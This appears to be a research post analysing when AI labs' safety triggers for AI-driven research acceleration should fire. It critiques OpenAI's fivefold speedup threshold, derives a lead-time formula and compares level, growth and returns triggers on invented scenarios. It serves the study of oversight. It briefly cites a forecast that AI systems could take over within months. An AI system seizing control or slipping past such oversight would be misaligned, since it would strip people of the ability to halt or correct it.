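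### Does OpenAI's threshold fire too late?

OpenAI's fivefold indicator has to hold "for several months" before the company must halt development. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that about three years of progress would accumulate before the halt. This estimate assumes that "several" means six and that the multiple climbs from 1 to 5 and stays there.

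Six months at five times the baseline pace is two and a half years of progress. A total of three years leaves half a year of progress for the climb from 1 to 5, which is enough only if the climb takes little more than two months. If the multiple doubled every six months, the climb would take fourteen months and add almost three years of progress. So three years is slightly too high for the waiting period and probably too low for the whole episode. The critic also doubts that the multiple would stop at 5. If it kept doubling every six months, the laboratory would make 3.6 years of progress during the wait and be at *m* = 10 when the halt began.

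The objection is right, but the critic's comparison with Anthropic's twofold threshold is less convincing, because the required observation period matters as much as the size of the speedup. A year at double speed allows two years of progress before the trigger fires, not much less than the two and a half years allowed by six months at fivefold speed. Anthropic avoids this delay because, as Cotra describes its July policy, a doubling that the company expects also counts. OpenAI could make a similar improvement by keeping its fivefold threshold but requiring the pace to last only one month, which would allow five months of progress.

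The critic's second complaint is that nobody could measure the threshold. The critic is right that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to judge whether two improvements are equivalent, or say how long "several months" is. The critic also suggests that a fivefold acceleration might be within measurement error, citing an Epoch AI estimate of algorithmic progress in pretraining with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

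That interval is wide, but not wide enough to support the claim. Suppose an analyst compares two periods and each estimate has an independent error of that size. A laboratory whose pace hadn't changed would almost never appear to have sped up fivefold, but it would appear to have doubled its pace about one time in twenty. A true fivefold speedup could be measured as anything from 2.2 to 11. Estimates from a few months of data would have larger errors. Even so, measurement error is a bigger problem for a threshold of 2, which the critic prefers, than for a threshold of 5.

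An alarm is also of little use if a company can ignore it. The critic points out that OpenAI's rules let it adjust its safeguards when a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Davidson's proposal would similarly let a company exceed its own speed limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival. Both rules are therefore weakest in a race, when progress is likely to be fastest. The critic would also take the decision away from the company, because the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

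#### A threshold based on task length

The critic proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. A good researcher needs roughly two months to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The horizon is doubling every three and a half months, so the critic estimates that the world has about two years to prepare.

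The estimate depends on what "two months" means. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, or 4.4 doublings from 16 hours, which would take 15 months at the recent growth rate. Two years is right only if the two months include nights and weekends. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but forecasts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. At threefold a year, the same 4.4 doublings would take 33 months.

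The larger difficulty is that the proposed threshold is about twenty times as long as 16 hours, which METR described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Someone would have to design tasks that take experts two months, and pay experts to do them, before anyone could tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. This alternative is more clearly defined than OpenAI's indicator, but it isn't yet easier to measure.

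#### Replies

No commenter on the post defends OpenAI's number. One would rather stop now, arguing that each new model shortens the path to superintelligence and makes a pause harder. Someone replied that a future limit is politically easier to accept than an immediate one.

A better defence is that the fivefold speedup is only the lagging indicator for Critical in OpenAI's framework. The leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent, is supposed to come first. The critic considers that too late as well, and notes that OpenAI gives no benchmark for it. The only early warning left is the High threshold, which requires only stronger security. The framework has no point between a good research assistant and a superhuman one at which OpenAI must slow down, and this gap seems a more serious fault than choosing a fivefold speedup over a twofold one.

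### When must an alarm sound?

Suppose the danger level is *M*, the multiple doubles every *D* months and a response takes τ months. If the alarm sounds at level *A*, the multiple will be *A* · 2^(τ/*D*) when the response is complete. Setting this equal to *M* gives the latest safe level for the alarm:

*A* = *M* · 2^(−τ/*D*)

For a danger level of 3, the alarm has to sound at these multiples:

| Multiple doubles every | 3-month response | 9-month response | 18-month response |
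|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2.75 | 2.31 | 1.78 |
| 12 months | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.06 |
| 6 months | 2.12 | 1.06 | below 1 |

With nine months to respond, an alarm at 2.3 is early enough if the multiple doubles every two years. If it doubles every six months, the alarm has to sound at 1.06, which nobody could distinguish from no speedup. A multiple of 1.06 would add 0.8 points a year to a baseline of 14 index points a year, while the slope between two scores half a year apart has a standard error of 5.7 points a year. The scores would have to be almost seven years apart for the difference to reach two standard errors. A value below 1 means the response would have to begin before there was any speedup.

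Any delay in measurement or publication counts as part of τ. The break that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining loss dates from February 2026, but OpenAI didn't publish the figures until 22 November. A government that relied on the publication would have learned of the break nine months late.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how long a response takes. About three months passed between its August warning about Astra's hacking ability and the model's release. In mid-August, OpenAI reported that many Astra workloads were still on hold until they met stricter isolation rules, and that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. This was one company tightening its own systems, whereas Davidson's protective measures include security that can withstand a well-resourced state, and sign-off on high-stakes decisions by a responsible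 outside body. Those would presumably take longer than three months, so nine months is not a pessimistic assumption.

#### If growth isn't steady

The formula assumes that the multiple keeps doubling at the same rate. Once AI does all the research and returns exceed 1, the growth rate rises with the multiple, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Suppose the multiple is 2 and growing at a rate that would double it in 24 months. With steady growth, it reaches 3 after 14 months and 10 after 56 months. With self-reinforcing growth, it reaches 3 after 11.5 months and 10 after 28. The formula is fairly safe to use when the danger level is close to the alarm, but it greatly overestimates the warning time when the danger level is far above it. If the rise is a one-time gain, the formula underestimates the warning time, because the multiple may never reach *M*.

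Nobody knows the current value of *D*. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic is an average since October 2025. If the pace jumped that October and has been constant since, the multiple is still 1.9 and isn't doubling. If it rose steadily from 1 and averaged 1.9 over the year, it had reached about 3.2 by October 2026 and was doubling every seven months. A government still has some time before *m* = 3 in the first case but none in the second.

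Some forecasters expect very little time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) respond to METR's result by predicting that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Earlier, the most bullish of them had given this only an even chance before 2029. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics. If these forecasts are right, a nine-month response that started when METR published would end in August 2027, possibly too late.

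Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the reading of a twofold speedup as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate by itself. Doubling the pace largely through more research labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block any such speedup. It doesn't rule out a shortage that starts to matter later, which he considers more plausible anyway. A level trigger that fires therefore gives only weak information about returns.

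### Four ways the multiple could rise

The triggers are easiest to compare on invented cases where every reading is exact and immediate. The danger level is again 3, and the response takes nine months. The level trigger fires when the speedup multiple reaches 2, the growth trigger when the multiple has risen 25% over the previous three months, and the returns trigger when the automated share times returns to research (*s*·*r*) exceeds 1.

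- Slow rise to a high plateau: the multiple grows by 8% a quarter from 1 to 6 and then stays there. New chips and the handover of work to AI drive the rise, and *s*·*r* remains below 1.
- Sudden jump: AI takes over the last large task that still needed people, and the multiple goes from 1.2 to 4 within a month. Even with full automation, *r* is only 0.8.
- One-off human discovery: the multiple rises from 1 to 2.3 over six months and goes no higher.
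- Self-sustaining growth from a low base: AI does all the research, but it is so expensive to run that the multiple starts at 1.2. Returns are 2, λ is 0.6, and software used to double every 12 months.

The table gives the lead time before the multiple reaches 3. In the third case the multiple never reaches 3, so any alarm is false.

| Trigger | Slow rise | Sudden jump | One-off discovery | Self-sustaining growth |
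|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 16 months | 10 days | false alarm | 10 months |
| Growth | miss | 17 days | false alarm | 7 months late |
| Returns | miss | miss | no alarm | 29 months |
| Level or growth | 16 months | 17 days | false alarm | 10 months |
| Level and growth | miss | 10 days | false alarm | 7 months late |
| Growth for scrutiny, level for obligations | 16 months | 10 days | scrutiny, then depends on the finding | 10 months |

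**The slow rise** is the best case for a level trigger. Growth of 8% a quarter looks unremarkable in any one reading, but the plateau brings six years of progress every year. AI's contribution can also keep growing during a plateau. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to make researchers ever more productive just to maintain the new pace. She estimates that a fourfold to ninefold uplift in productivity was enough to double Anthropic's pace of progress at first, but that the company may now need about tenfold.

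**The sudden jump** leaves too little time to respond under any of these rules. The growth trigger fires a week before the level trigger, which makes no difference when the response takes nine months. With quarterly readings, both would probably fire after the multiple had passed 3. If *r* were 1.2 instead of 0.8, the returns trigger would fire too, but in the same month as the jump. Only a task test would help, because if a model passes, the company can keep its researchers from using it until the protections are ready.

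**The one-off discovery** resembles 2024, when reasoning models arrived and the pace of progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled without much help from AI. Mythos Preview may have been another case. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that it was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

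A returns trigger will go off here if the discovery misleads the analyst. Davidson reasons that when progress turns out to be easier than expected, as with reinforcement learning, research effort must produce more progress than people had thought. This inference is sensible, but it means a human discovery can raise the estimate of *r* and set off the trigger.

A level trigger that counts only speedups caused by AI would avoid this false alarm, if someone could establish the cause. Davidson proposes that the company pause at least temporarily while it investigates, and says many of the protections may be needed even if people caused the speedup. This makes sense for any danger that comes from lack of time, because faster progress leaves defenders less time whether people or AI caused it.

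The growth trigger fails most surprisingly under **self-sustaining growth**. The multiple grows by only 6% in the first quarter because the pace is still low, despite the strong feedback. Growth doesn't reach 25% a quarter until the multiple is nearly 5. A growth trigger set at 10% would fire 11 months before the danger level, slightly ahead of the level trigger. But with the errors estimated above for quarterly scores at *m* = 2, it would also fire in over 40% of quarters in which nothing had changed.

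The returns trigger gives far more warning, 29 months, but that figure assumes an exact measurement of *r*, which nobody has. The trigger can also fire too early to be useful. If *r* were 1.2 instead of 2, with the same λ, the multiple would take more than seven years to reach 3, and a company that halted on the first day would give up years of progress that might have been safe.

Realistic measurement also shortens the level trigger's warning. Under Davidson's 18-month rule, the warning falls from 16 months to 7 in the slow rise and from 10 months to less than 2 in the self-sustaining case. In the sudden jump, the rule fires 5 months after the event.

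### Combining the triggers

A rule that fires on either level or growth always gives the earlier of the two warnings. In the examples, that is only a week earlier than the level trigger alone. The rule also raises every false alarm that the growth trigger would, and at *m* = 2 measurement noise would set off the growth trigger in more than a third of quarters. If each alarm meant a halt, a company would halt for no reason in most years and would soon stop taking the alarm seriously.

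Requiring *both* conditions removes most alarms due to noise, but it misses the slow rise and detects self-sustaining growth late. It also doesn't prevent an alarm from the one-off discovery, because a discovery large enough to double the pace within months satisfies both conditions.

In the third design, fast growth triggers scrutiny, such as an outside inquiry into its cause, and a high level triggers obligations, such as stronger safeguards or a halt. Noise in the growth readings matters much less here, because a false alarm leads to an inquiry. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests how much work an inquiry takes. According to Bot Mutiny, it required the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks and about fifteen interviews.

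An inquiry of that length could be quick enough for the one-off discovery. The growth trigger fires when the multiple reaches 1.25, which is 15 weeks before it reaches 2. The investigators would finish about four weeks before the obligations took effect, in time to report that people had made the discovery.

They might not be able to say so with confidence. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", even for researchers who saw it in full. The rule therefore needs a default for unresolved cases. Under Davidson's wording, AI only has to be a *plausible* cause, so the company would have to show that something else was responsible. This default would cause some unnecessary halts. Requiring proof that AI was responsible would instead let a company continue for as long as the evidence remained ambiguous.

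If only growth prompted scrutiny, it would still start too late in the slow and self-sustaining cases, because the level trigger fires first in both. Also starting an inquiry at a multiple of 1.5 would fix this, giving 27 months of warning before the danger level in the slow rise and 19 months in the self-sustaining case. The readings would be noisy at that level too, but again a false alarm would lead only to an inquiry.

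The company could also combine level and growth by applying the lead-time formula directly. It would act when the multiple, projected forward by the length of the response, would reach the danger level. If *m* is 2 and the response takes nine months, growth of 8% a quarter gives a projected multiple of 2.5, so the company could wait. At 25% a quarter, the projected multiple is 3.9 and the company would have to act. This is the most logical rule if the growth rate is known, but with current data the growth rate is the least reliable number in the calculation, and compounding it over three quarters magnifies the error.

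Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a scheme with a similar division between a measurement and a judgement, but for capability instead of speed. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for pretraining loss as a shared measure that can inform safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

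Any such halt can lead to a sudden jump. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies held back by a limit on pretraining would spend the time finding better ways to train. If a laboratory stopped large training runs for six months but its researchers kept working at *m* = 2, it could have a year's worth of improvements ready for the first run afterwards. gw attributes OpenAI's recent progress to the same kind of buildup without a deliberate pause, in which two years of accumulated research took effect at once. A trigger that halts training therefore also needs a rule for how fast the laboratory may resume.
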